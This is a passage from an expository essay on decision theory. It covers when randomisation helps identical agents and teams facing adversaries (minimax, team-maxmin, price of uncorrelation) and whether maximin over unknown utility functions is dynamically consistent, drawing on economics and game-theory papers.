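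Taxis with different instructions can get 2. If they must run the same program and their observations don't distinguish them, a program without randomness sends them to the same group and they get 1. If each independently goes to work with probability p, they go to different groups with probability 2p(1 − p), so the expected payoff is 1 + 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5.

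The averaging argument still holds for one taxi alone. If the other taxi tosses a fair coin, this one gets 1.5 whether it goes home, goes to work or tosses a coin too. The loss comes from replacing both coin tosses with the same fixed choice, which is unavoidable without randomness when both taxis run the same program.

The taxis need separate coins so that they have a chance of doing different things. A coin that both could see would leave them with 1. In the coordination game, the partners need a shared number instead, so that they do the same thing.

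The best shared policy can be a biased coin toss. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2021), in *Symmetry, Equilibria, and Robustness in Common-Payoff Games*, place four radio stations at the corners of a square, with a neighbourhood at each corner. People can hear every station except the one diagonally opposite. A neighbourhood is worth 2 if it can hear both weather and music, 1 if it can hear only weather, and 0 if it can't hear the weather. If all four stations must follow the same policy, each should broadcast music with probability √2 − 1, or about 41%, and weather otherwise. The expected total is then about 6.6. Without randomness, the best total is 4, which they get by all broadcasting the weather. If neighbouring stations could follow different policies, the total could be 8.

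Randomising is not always worthwhile for identical agents either. Emmons and colleagues also consider ten robots that get 1 if they all choose action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the others choose c, and 0 otherwise. If each robot chose b with probability 1/10 and c the rest of the time, exactly one would choose b only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

### Predictors who cannot see the coin

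The other assumption behind the averaging argument, that the prior doesn't depend on the policy, fails when someone can predict what you will do. Yudkowsky's example is playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows how you choose your moves. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, any method without randomness gets −1 every time, while choosing each move with probability 1/3 gets 0 on average. Fixing the draw at "rock" would lower this average to −1, because the opponent would then switch to paper.

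The same can happen with utility functions. Suppose a predictor knows the probability p that a person takes A, but not how their coin will land, and brings about whichever of u_A and u_B is worse for that policy. The person's expected utility is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest when p is 1/2. So someone who is certain they face this predictor should toss a fair coin, even though they only care about expected utility.

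Wei Dai used this kind of case in reply to Christiano. He argued that randomness can be useful to a Bayesian whose prior gives significant weight to environments where something searches for the worst input to their decision algorithm, or does something equivalent, and he thought a Bayesian's prior should give such environments that weight. This conflicts with Christiano's statement that randomness is "never useful" under an agent's own prior. That statement holds only if the environment doesn't respond to the agent's choice of algorithm.

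How probable the predictor must be for the coin to be better depends on the person's other beliefs. Let q be the probability of the predictor, and suppose that without it u_A has a probability of 0.7. Taking A for certain is worth 0.7(1 − q), since the predictor would make it worth 0. The fair coin is worth 0.5 in either case, so it is better if q is above 2/7, or about 29%. With an even prior, the coin is better for any positive q.

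In the coordination game, a much smaller probability is enough. With ε = 0.01 and u uniform between 0 and 2, a fixed threshold at 1 beats the shared random threshold by only about 0.0008. If an opponent who knows the policies but not R picks u to maximise regret, the fixed threshold gets about 0.5 and the random one about 1. Partners who maximise expected utility should therefore prefer the random threshold if they think the chance of such an opponent is above about 0.2%.

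Wei Dai added that nobody knew how to derive the probability of such adversaries, whether intentional or accidental, from a general prior that favours simple hypotheses. A commenter named Peter had offered an argument of this kind about Quicksort under *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. The worst-case list for a short program also has a short description, namely "the list that is worst for this program". Under a prior that favours short descriptions, this list is far more likely than a typical list of the same length. Peter proposed shuffling each list according to a long random string before sorting it, so that the worst case no longer has a short description.

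Peter's example differs from Wei Dai's because the prior over lists stays the same whichever program one uses. The averaging argument still applies, so some fixed string must do at least as well as a fresh random one. But the string has to be long and patternless, and the obvious way to get one is to draw it at random. Another commenter noted that ordinary random number generators start from only 16 to 32 random bits. Shuffling with one would add almost nothing to the description's length.

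## How much does shared randomness gain a team against an opponent?

Partners who want a policy that does well under every utility function can imagine that an opponent chooses the function and loses whatever the partners gain. Game theorists have measured how much a team loses in such zero-sum games if its members can't share a random draw.

### The minimax theorem

Suppose a single decision-maker has finitely many fixed policies and finitely many candidate utility functions. Let v(i, j) be the expected utility of policy i under utility function j. The decision-maker picks policy i with probability x_i, and an opponent who knows these probabilities but not the draw picks j. The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that

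max_x min_j Σ_i x_i v(i, j) = min_π max_i Σ_j π_j v(i, j),

where π ranges over all priors. The left side is the highest expected utility that a randomised policy can guarantee. The right side is what the best fixed policy is worth under the prior that is worst for the decision-maker, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. Lecture notes from the University of Washington, *Duality and the Minimax theorem*, derive the theorem from linear programming, which also provides an efficient way to find the best probabilities.

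The averaging argument proves half of the theorem, that the left side can't exceed the right. The more surprising half is that if for every prior some fixed policy is worth at least v, then there is a single randomised policy worth at least v under every utility function.

In the two-option example with u_B multiplied by 10, the maximin choice guarantees 10/11. The least favourable prior puts probability 10/11 on u_A, which makes A worth 10/11 and B worth 10 × 1/11, the same amount. No policy is worth more than 10/11 under that prior, so none can guarantee more.

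A picture shows why the theorem holds. With two utility functions, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its expected utilities under the two functions. A random draw between two policies can produce any point on the straight line between them, which makes the set of achievable points convex.

Now suppose no achievable point exceeds v in both coordinates. Since the set of achievable points is convex, a straight line separates it from the points that exceed v in both coordinates. The line's slope gives the weights of a prior under which no policy is worth more than v.

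### Why the theorem can fail for a team

Team members who share a random draw can use any probability distribution over their joint policies, so the team counts as one player and the theorem applies. Members who randomise privately are limited to product distributions, in which each member's choice is independent of the others'. These distributions don't form a convex set, since "both choose X" and "both choose Y" are product distributions, but choosing between them with a single coin toss produces a distribution that isn't.

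*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) illustrates this with a version of matching pennies. Ada and Bertrand play as a team against the Devil. All three simultaneously name heads or tails, and the team wins if all three match. The Devil's choice corresponds to the unknown utility function.

Suppose Ada and Bertrand randomise privately and name heads with probabilities a and b. They win with probability ab if the Devil names heads and (1 − a)(1 − b) if he names tails. The product of these two probabilities is a(1 − a) × b(1 − b), which is at most 1/16, so the smaller probability is at most 1/4, and this is the team's best guarantee. But if the Devil must commit to his probabilities first, Ada and Bertrand can both name his more likely side and win at least half the time.

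In the picture, the points for "both heads" and "both tails" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The best independent policies lie on a curve between them that bends toward the origin and passes through (1/4, 1/4). A shared coin lets the team reach the straight line between them, which passes through (1/2, 1/2).

Taylor's coordination game has the same gap. If the noise is small, then for any given prior over u, some fixed threshold has small expected regret, but without R, no pair of policies has small regret at every u.

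A prior that is bad for the partners has to concentrate on values of u near 1. If ε is 0.01 and u is uniform between 0.885 and 1.115, a threshold of 1 has an expected regret of about 0.029, and so does always choosing X. Other common thresholds do no better and, by the averaging argument, neither does drawing a common threshold at random. So no such rule can guarantee a regret below about 0.029 at every u. The rule with T uniform between 0.9 and 1.1 guarantees a regret of at most 0.047, so its largest regret is at most about 1.6 times the lowest possible for a rule of this kind.

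The gap disappears if the partners measure the worst case by utility instead of regret. The game then has a saddle point, where the partners always choose X, the opponent chooses u = 0, and neither side can gain by switching. Meshram shows that if a game between teams has a saddle point, random signals that are independent of the environment don't help either team. Partners who follow maximin therefore don't need R, unlike partners who follow minimax regret.

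The theorem extends to games between two teams if the members of each team share randomness. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, prove under technical conditions that a saddle point then exists, even with continuous observations and actions. Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra (2021), in *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games*, point out that there may be no saddle point if team members randomise independently. Without a saddle point, the outcome depends on which team has to commit first.

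### Team-maxmin equilibrium

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced a name for the best that a team can do without shared randomness. The members choose independent probabilities that maximise the team's expected payoff against the opponent's best reply. Together with a suitable strategy for the opponent, these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing their own strategy alone. It is also the best Nash equilibrium for the team.

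In the team-maxmin equilibrium of matching pennies, all three players toss fair coins, and the team wins 1/4 of the time. If Ada switches to always naming heads, that doesn't change. If she and Bertrand both switched while the Devil kept tossing his coin, they would win half the time. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out because it requires only that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

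Other Nash equilibria can be much worse. Suppose Ada and Bertrand both name tails and the Devil names heads. The team always loses, and neither member can prevent this by switching alone. Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) use a similar example in *Team-maxmin equilibrium* to show that players with the same goal may get nothing unless they plan their strategies together.

*Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) compares a team to a single coordinator who acts for each member in turn and forgets their own earlier actions. Private randomness means tossing a new coin for each member, and shared randomness means drawing one plan before the game and following it throughout. The absent-minded driver did better with new tosses because no single plan could treat the two exits differently. The coordinator, however, knows which member they are acting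 for and can follow any plan, so a single draw is always at least as good as new tosses.

### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico and colleagues define the price of uncorrelation as the payoff the team can guarantee with shared randomness divided by the payoff it can guarantee without. A price of 1 means shared randomness doesn't help.

Their worst case is matching pennies with more options. The team scores 1 if all its members and the opponent name the same one of m actions, and 0 otherwise. With shared randomness, the members agree on a random action and match the opponent with probability 1/m. Without it, the best they can do is for each to pick an action at random, and each of them then has to match the opponent separately. For m = 10:

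| Teammates | Guarantee with shared randomness | Guarantee without it | Price of uncorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

Shared randomness multiplies the team's guarantee in this game by m^(n−2), where n is the number of players including the opponent. Basilico and colleagues prove that the gain can't be larger in any game where each player has m actions and no payoff is negative. Their proof converts a shared plan into private ones. The first member plays each action with the same probability as under the shared plan, and every other member picks uniformly at random from the actions the plan might assign them. Each combination of actions then occurs with at least 1/m^(n−2) of its probability under the shared plan. Since payoffs are never negative, the team keeps at least that fraction of its guarantee.

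Orzech and Rinard (2023) write the same bound as m^(n−1) in *Correlated vs. Uncorrelated Randomness in Adversarial Congestion Team Games*, because their n counts only the team's members.

The ratio between the payoffs a team can guarantee with and without shared randomness depends on where the payoff scale starts. If a loss in the matching game were worth 1 and a win 2, two teammates with ten actions each could guarantee 1.1 with shared randomness and 1.01 without it. The ratio would fall from 10 to about 1.09, although the chances of winning would not change.

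In the coordination game, the price is 1 if the partners measure their guarantee by utility. For regret, the corresponding ratio is the smallest guaranteed regret without R divided by the smallest with it. This ratio exceeds 10 for ε = 0.01 and 100 for ε = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as the noise shrinks. The bound of m^(n−2) doesn't apply here, because it concerns payoffs, not regrets, and because each partner is choosing among infinitely many policies, not just between X and Y.

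### Sharing draws and sharing information

Sometimes only part of a team can share a random draw. In *Dicey Games*, Brice and colleagues add a third member, Claude, to Ada and Bertrand's team and ask what happens if each pair shares a random number that the other member can't see.

| Shared random numbers | Best guaranteed chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 1/8 |
| One, shared by two members | 1/4 |
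| Three, one for each pair | about 0.278 |
| One, shared by all three members | 1/2 |

In the best strategy for three pairs, each member sees two numbers between 0 and 1 and names heads if both are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three name heads if all the numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three name tails if at least two of the numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The two probabilities are equal, at about 0.278, when α is about 0.347. The gain over 1/4 is small because no number is visible to the whole team.

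Brice and colleagues also prove that a team facing an opponent with k actions never needs to divide the range of any random number into more than k intervals. The Devil has only two actions, so a biased coin for each pair is enough.

Sharing information about the opponent's move helps a team more than sharing a random number. In *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, Celli and Gatti (2018) add a spy to the matching game who sees the opponent's action but whose own actions don't affect the score. With ten actions and two other teammates, the team always wins if the spy can talk to them during play. It wins 10% of the time if the whole team can only agree on a random plan beforehand, and 1% if its members must randomise privately.

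### When a mismatch is less costly

Shared randomness helps the team so much in the matching game because the whole team scores nothing if even one member fails to match. Orzech and Rinard study a milder case, in which drivers travel through a road network and interceptors can slow them down on some roads but can't block them.

In the simplest version, m separate roads lead from the start to the destination. Each road used costs the team 1, however many drivers take it. An interceptor picks one road and adds α to its cost. With shared randomness, all the drivers take the same random road, and the team's expected cost is 1 + α/m. If n drivers each pick a road independently at random, they use m(1 − (1 − 1/m)ⁿ) different roads on average, and each road used still has an expected cost of 1 + α/m. The price of uncorrelation is therefore the average number of different roads the drivers use when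 they choose independently.

The table compares this with the matching game, for ten roads and α = 100.

| Drivers or teammates | Cost with shared randomness | Cost without it | Price on the roads | Price in the matching game with ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 20.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 29.8 | 2.7 | 100 |
| 5 | 11 | 45.0 | 4.1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 11 | 71.6 | 6.5 | 1,000,000,000 |

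The price on the roads can't exceed the number of drivers or the number of roads. Orzech and Rinard prove a similar result for all networks, but they replace the number of roads with the fewest road segments whose removal would cut the start off from the destination.

The calculation assumes that α is large. If α were only 1, two drivers who picked roads separately would lose 2.09 on average. They would lose only 2 if they agreed on one road in advance, even though the interceptor would always pick it.

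The price of uncorrelation is also low in most games that weren't designed to make it high. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games of each size they tested, with payoffs between 0 and 1. For two teammates and an opponent, the average price of uncorrelation settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew. In a random game, a team that fails to coordinate usually still gets some payoff. In one class of games about firms competing on price, however, the price of uncorrelation seemed to rise with the number of actions.

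A team may also be able to make up for a lack of shared randomness by taking more time. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to get through a door guarded by an opponent who can scan one robot in each round. If exactly one robot tries to get through and the opponent isn't scanning it, the team wins. If the opponent is scanning it, the team can try again. If both robots try at once, they break and the team loses.

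With a shared coin that picks one robot each round, the robots get through with probability 1, after two rounds on average. Without a shared coin, each robot can try to cross with a small probability ε in each round. Whichever robot the opponent scans, the team wins a given round with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses it with probability ε², so it eventually wins with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.01, the team has a 99% chance of success but needs 100 rounds on average. The partners in the coordination game have only one round, so they can't use more rounds to raise their chance of success.

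### Two teams

The opponent may also be a team. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, study how much a team of k players can gain against another team of k players by committing to its strategy last. When k = 1, it gains nothing, by the minimax theorem. If each player has two actions, the largest possible gain is 2(1 − 2^(1−k)).

This is twice what a team can lose in the two-action matching game by not sharing randomness, if a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With shared randomness, a team of k breaks even. Without it, the team wins with probability 2^(−k), so its expected score is 2^(1−k) − 1. The loss is doubled because either team can be the one that has to commit first and randomise privately. The gain from committing last can be as much as 1 for teams of two, which is half the difference between a certain loss and a certain win, and about 1.996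 for teams of ten.

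## Is it consistent to fear the worst utility function but not the worst coin toss?

Someone who uses the criterion "worst utility, average draw" assumes the worst about the utility function but trusts the odds of the coin. Economists have shown that this combination can produce a complete and transitive ranking of the options. But after the coin has landed, the person may no longer want the resulting option.

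### Maxmin under risk

Maccheroni (2002), in *Maxmin under risk*, describes a cautious person who has to choose between lotteries without a clear idea of what the outcomes are worth. A lottery is a list of outcomes with known probabilities. The person has a set U of candidate utility functions and values a lottery p at

V(p) = min E_p[u], taken over all u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected utility of p under u. The person takes the probabilities in p at face value and is pessimistic only about u. In the two-option coin example, the formula gives the same scores as "worst utility, average draw".

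Maccheroni derives the formula from conditions on the person's choices. In plain words, they are:

- The person can rank any two lotteries, and the ranking is transitive.
- The ranking is continuous, so tiny changes in the probabilities don't cause sudden reversals.
- If two lotteries are equally good, a random choice between them is at least as good as either.
- Mixing two lotteries with the same chance of the best possible outcome doesn't change which of them is better.

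Expected utility theory has a stronger condition, the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with any third lottery doesn't change how the person ranks them. It follows that a random choice between two equally good lotteries is exactly as good as either. The coin example violates this, since A and B are each worth 0 but the coin toss between them is worth 1/2.

The best outcome is special because one can scale the utility functions so that they all give it the value 1. If the person gets this outcome with probability 1/2 and a lottery p otherwise, the result is worth 1/2 plus half the value of p under every utility function, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. Mixing with B can change the ranking, because replacing half of A with B raises A's worst case from 0 to 1/2, while mixing B with itself leaves its worst case at 0.

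The taste for mixing follows from the formula. If the person gets p with probability λ and q otherwise, then

V(λp + (1 − λ)q) = min (λE_p[u] + (1 − λ)E_q[u]) ≥ λV(p) + (1 − λ)V(q).

The left side uses the single utility function that is worst for the whole mixture, while the right side uses the worst function for p and the worst function for q, which can be different. The two sides differ when no single function is worst for both, as with A and B.

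Cerreia-Vioglio (2009), in *Maxmin Expected Utility on a Subjective State Space*, explains the coin's appeal similarly. A cautious person who takes A outright already expects it to be the worse option. Tossing a coin exposes them to nothing worse than they already expect and gives them a chance of the better option.

He also proves a converse. If someone's ranking of lotteries is complete, transitive and suitably continuous, and they never dislike mixing equally good ones, they choose as if they were taking the worst value over a set of utility functions. These values may be transformed versions of the expected utilities, so Maccheroni's formula is a special case.

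### Caution measured in money

Maccheroni's minimum compares numbers from different utility functions, so it depends on how one scales them. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, avoid this problem for lotteries over money by using certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent under a utility function v is the sure amount that is exactly as good as the lottery, or

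c(p, v) = v⁻¹(E_p[v]).

The person calculates the certainty equivalent c(p, v) for each v in a set W and takes the lowest, so V(p) = inf c(p, v). For example, someone might think an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500 to them. If they are cautious, they will pay at most $3,500 for it. Multiplying v by 10 doesn't change any certainty equivalent.

The main axiom is negative certainty independence. Suppose someone finds a lottery at least as good as a sure amount. If each is replaced by a mixture that gives the original option with probability λ and the same third lottery otherwise, they must still find the mixture with the original lottery at least as good as the one with the sure amount. Losing its certainty can therefore make the sure amount less attractive relative to the lottery, but not more attractive. The other axioms require a complete, transitive and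 continuous ranking in which more money is better.

This allows a well-known departure from expected utility. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and also between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice is the first with both chances divided by four, so someone who maximises expected utility should choose the same prize both times. More than half took the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000.

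Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with just two utility functions, u₁(x) = −exp(−0.0002x) and u₂(x) = x^0.8:

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under u₁ | Certainty equivalent under u₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 2,904 | 3,026 | 2,904 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 598 | 530 | 530 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 583 | 535 | 535 |

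Uncertainty about the utility function lowers the value of the 80% chance but cannot affect the sure 3,000.

The same two functions can produce a taste for mixing. The next table uses two made-up lotteries.

| Lottery | Certainty equivalent under u₁ | Certainty equivalent under u₂ | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 or nothing, with equal chances | 901 | 841 | 841 |
| 10% chance of 6,000, otherwise 500 | 845 | 921 | 845 |
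| Coin toss between these two lotteries | 873 | 881 | 873 |

The coin toss is worth more than either lottery because the first lottery has its lower value under u₂ and the second has its lower value under u₁.

The model is narrower than Maccheroni's, because all the functions in W agree that more money is better and the person is unsure only about how much risk to accept. It doesn't cover the original coin example, where u_A and u_B disagree about which outcome is better. *Caution and reference effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2024) extends the idea of caution to people who are unsure how to trade one good against another. Such a person may offer little for a mug but demand a lot to give one up, because they fear overpaying when they buy and undercharging when they sell.

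Cautious expected utility, which is pessimistic about the utility function, also differs from rank-dependent utility, an older theory in which people know their utility function but distort the probabilities. A pessimist in the older theory gives extra weight to the worse outcomes, and might treat a 1/2 chance of winning as if it were 1/4 even though they know the coin is fair. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues report that the two theories overlap only when both reduce to expected utility.

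### A safe option

Now add to the two-option coin example a safe option C, worth 0.4 under both utility functions.

| | Under u_A | Under u_B | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss: coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Before or after the toss: C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| After the coin lands on A: keep A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After the coin lands on B: keep B | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the toss, the coin is the best choice. Once it lands on A, a person who applies the same criterion again prefers C, because A's worst case is 0 and C's is 0.4. The same happens if it lands on B. So they will want to abandon their plan however the coin lands. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency.

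Fearing the worst utility function but not the worst coin toss can lead to a sure loss. Suppose that switching to C after the toss lowers utility by 0.1 under either utility function. The person tosses the coin, sees it land on A, switches to C and ends up with a utility of 0.3. They could have had 0.4 by choosing C at the start.

A person who foresees this will take C at once and avoid the fee, but will get 0.4 instead of the coin's 0.5. Even if C isn't available, they may want to toss the coin again each time it lands, because a new toss always has a better worst case than the option they are holding.

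The example works for any safe option worth between 0 and 0.5. Minimax regret has the same problem. Before the toss, the coin's largest regret is 0.5 and C's is 0.6, but after the toss A's largest regret is 1. Cautious expected utility has the problem too. In the example with money lotteries, someone offered a sure 860 would rather toss the coin, which is worth 873 to them. After the toss, they would prefer the 860, because neither lottery is worth more than 845 to them.

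Someone who maximises expected utility doesn't change their mind in this way. With an even prior, A is worth 0.5 both before and after the toss. The pessimist does, because they apply the criterion twice with different information. Judging again after the toss amounts to letting their imagined opponent pick the utility function again after seeing the result.

Partners in the coordination game face the same temptation if they see R and can still talk. Suppose ε = 0.01 and they draw R = 0.9, which sets their shared threshold at 1.08. Their largest possible regret is 0.56, and they could lower it to 0.50 by agreeing on a threshold of 1 instead. But if they do this after every draw, their threshold is fixed again and they lose the guarantee of 0.047.

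If they can't talk, they have less reason to abandon the plan. If only one partner moved to a threshold of 1, that partner would choose Y when u is 1.04, while the other still chose X. They would get nothing and have a regret of 1.04.

### Keeping the option the coin picked

One response is to commit to the result before the toss, for example by asking a friend to toss the coin and carry out the choice, or by writing a program that does so. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a version that needs no outside help, which he called resolute choice. A resolute person makes the best plan and then follows it because it was the best plan, even if they would choose differently when starting afresh.

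Not everyone can obey a coin toss. Saito (2014), in *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty*, considers someone who slightly prefers betting on red to betting on black. If the coin selects black, they may be unable to make themselves bet on it.

Another response is that the person should apply the criterion only ex ante, and not again after the toss. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that chances a person has already taken can still matter to them. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. When the coin picks her daughter, she doesn't want to toss again, because her son has had his chance. Likewise, a person holding A can say that A came from a procedure that gave u_B a fair chance.

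This explanation fits the mother's case better than the pessimist's. The mother cares about fairness, and the toss has achieved it by the time she hands over the treat. The pessimist tossed the coin to protect themselves against a bad utility function, but A is still worth 0 if u_B is true.

The minimax theorem suggests another way to keep A. The worst prior for the person gives probability 1/2 to each utility function. If they still use this prior after the toss, A is worth 0.5 to them and C is worth 0.4, so they keep A. They are then maximising expected utility under a prior they chose because it is pessimistic, not because they believe it.

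A third response is to judge only ex post. The person finds the worst case for each side of the coin and averages the results, which gives the coin a value of 0. They choose C before the toss and still want it afterwards. Saito cites a result by Jürgen Eichberger, Simon Grant and David Kelsey that a dynamically consistent person has no preference for randomising. But this person turns down the coin, which has an expected utility of 0.5 under both u_A and u_B, for C, which is worth only 0.4 under each. If they trust the odds, they have picked the worse option under every utility function they consider possible.

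Moderate pessimism about the coin reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the person treats a 1/2 chance of the good outcome as 1/4, as in the earlier example of distorted probabilities. Before the toss, the coin is worth 1/4 to them under both utility functions, so they prefer C and never toss. But if C were worth only 0.2, they would toss the coin and then prefer C to the result. In *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, Dean and Ortoleva combine both kinds of caution in a theory of people who use the worst of several probability distributions for unknown events and the worst of several distortions for known odds.

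### Raiffa's coin

An older version of the argument about unknown utility functions concerns unknown probabilities. In 1961, Ellsberg described two urns of red and black balls. One has 50 of each colour, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays 1 if the person names the colour drawn. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather bet on the urn with known proportions. No single probability for red can explain this, because if the chance of red in the unknown urn is below 1/2, the chance of black must be above 1/2.

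Raiffa replied that these people can remove the uncertainty by tossing a coin to choose the colour, which gives them an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. The known urn offers the same chance, so they have no reason to prefer it.

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published the standard model of the preference that Raiffa criticised. In their model, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and values each option at its lowest expected utility over the set. If the person thinks the unknown urn could contain any proportion of red balls, they value either bet on that urn at 0 and a bet on the known urn at 1/2.

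Their axioms resemble Maccheroni's. Averaging the payoffs of two equally good options, colour by colour, never makes the person worse off. Mixing each of two options with the same sure payoff doesn't change which is better. The axioms don't determine the value of a coin toss that happens before someone draws the ball, because in their framework the unknown event comes first and the lottery follows. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, examine the reverse order, with the randomising device first.

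Saito points out that Raiffa's argument assumes that the person believes the coin removes the uncertainty, is free to choose the colour, and can commit to the result. Ellsberg had noted that his questions didn't let people choose both a colour and an urn. If someone can only choose between red in one urn and red in the other, they can't use a coin to choose the colour.

According to Saito, Christoph Kuzmics showed in 2013 that someone who is averse to uncertainty will behave as if they were not, provided they can randomise in their head, stick to the result and regard it as removing the uncertainty.

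### People who differ about whether a coin helps

Saito's own model gives each person a number δ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly they believe randomising removes the uncertainty. They value a randomisation at δ times its value judged ball by ball, plus (1 − δ) times its value judged toss by toss. They pick the randomisation over their available options that has the highest total.

If we replace the colour of the ball with the true utility function, the fair coin between A and B is worth

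δ × 1/2 + (1 − δ) × 0 = δ/2.

It therefore beats C, which is worth 0.4, only if δ is above 0.8. A person with δ = 1 follows "worst utility, average draw". A person with δ = 0 averages the worst cases over the two sides of the coin, as the ex post judge does. Saito considers both views legitimate and says the correct one depends on the person. He adds that judging toss by toss makes more sense if the person thinks the colour is settled only after the toss.

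Ke and Zhang (2020), in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, build this timing into their model. The person believes that nature picks a scenario before they act and picks a probability distribution from that scenario after they act. Randomising protects them against a bad scenario but not against a bad distribution within it.

To apply this to the coin example, let π be the probability of u_A. Suppose one scenario allows any π from 0.6 to 1 and the other any π from 0 to 0.4.

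| | First scenario | Second scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Take B | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The coin improves the worst case from 0 to 0.3, but someone who trusted it fully would value it at 0.5. The coin would be worth 0.5 here too if each scenario settled the utility function completely, and 0 if a single scenario contained every π.

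Saito's δ is a belief about the coin, so two people can disagree about it while agreeing on everything else. In Ke and Zhang's model, people disagree about when nature chooses, which is sometimes a question of fact. If the urn was filled and a ball drawn yesterday, it is hard to see how the draw could depend on a coin tossed today.

### Giving up maximin

Some decision theorists conclude that maximin is at fault. *Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares it with several alternatives, using a bent coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 28% and 70%. The table shows three of the paper's six gambles, plus a mixture of two of them.

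| Gamble | Payoff on heads | Payoff on tails | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Third | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Fifth | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| Third with probability 80%, second with probability 20% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

A person who uses maximin and doesn't randomise takes the fifth gamble, even though it doesn't have the highest expected payoff for any chance of heads. The second gamble is best when that chance is below 40%, the third is best from 40% to two thirds, and a gamble that pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails is best above two thirds.

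A person who can randomise and trusts the odds does better with the mixture, which guarantees an expected payoff of 2.4. But every gamble they might draw has a lowest expected payoff below 2.35, so after the draw they will want the fifth gamble instead, which plays the same role as the safe option C.

Isaac Levi championed an alternative, E-admissibility, which permits any option that maximises expected utility under at least one of the probability distributions. It rules out the fifth gamble and C, since at every prior either A or B is worth at least 0.5. Someone who follows this rule never switches from A to C after the toss.

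But they also have no particular reason to toss. E-admissibility permits taking A, which is worth 0 if u_B is true, so it no longer guarantees protection against the worst utility function.

Troffaes doesn't say whether E-admissibility or maximin is better. He notes that E-admissibility permits fewer options as the person learns more, while maximin usually selects one option even in complete ignorance. He thinks maximin suits someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution.

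He also notes that the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld compared the two rules and argued against maximin when decisions come one after another. The safe-option example gives one reason for concern. If the person has to commit to following the coin before seeing how it lands, they can guarantee 0.5. If they look first and can still change their mind, they end up with C and get 0.4. They should therefore be willing to give up as much as 0.1 to avoid looking first. Someone who maximises expected utility would never give up anything to avoid free information that they could ignore.

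Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, instead questions the demand for consistency. He argues that people facing unknown probabilities should look for robust choices, and that because what counts as robust depends on the context, they can legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions. On this view, it isn't a mistake to want the coin when it is available and C when it isn't. Even if this excuses the change of mind, a person who pays to switch still loses the fee.

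### Unknown utility functions are not quite like unknown urns

Both problems can be written as a table of expected utilities. The columns are the possible colours of the ball in Ellsberg's problem and the candidate utility functions in the coin example. The safe-option argument uses only the numbers in the table, so it applies to both.

However, the columns are harder to compare when they represent utility functions than when they represent the colour of a ball. In Ellsberg's problem, the same utility function values the prize whichever colour is drawn, so the payoffs are already on one scale. Unknown utility functions must first be put on a common scale. Certainty equivalents provide one for money, but nothing similar exists for a choice between two careers.

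Another difference is that a sure outcome can be unsafe when utilities are unknown, because every available outcome may be good under one utility function and bad under another. Someone who fears an unknown urn can always take a sure payment, which has the same value for every colour. The safe option C is therefore a special assumption when utilities are unknown. Without an option like it, someone who doesn't know their utility function can still be tempted to toss the coin again, but has nothing safe to switch to.

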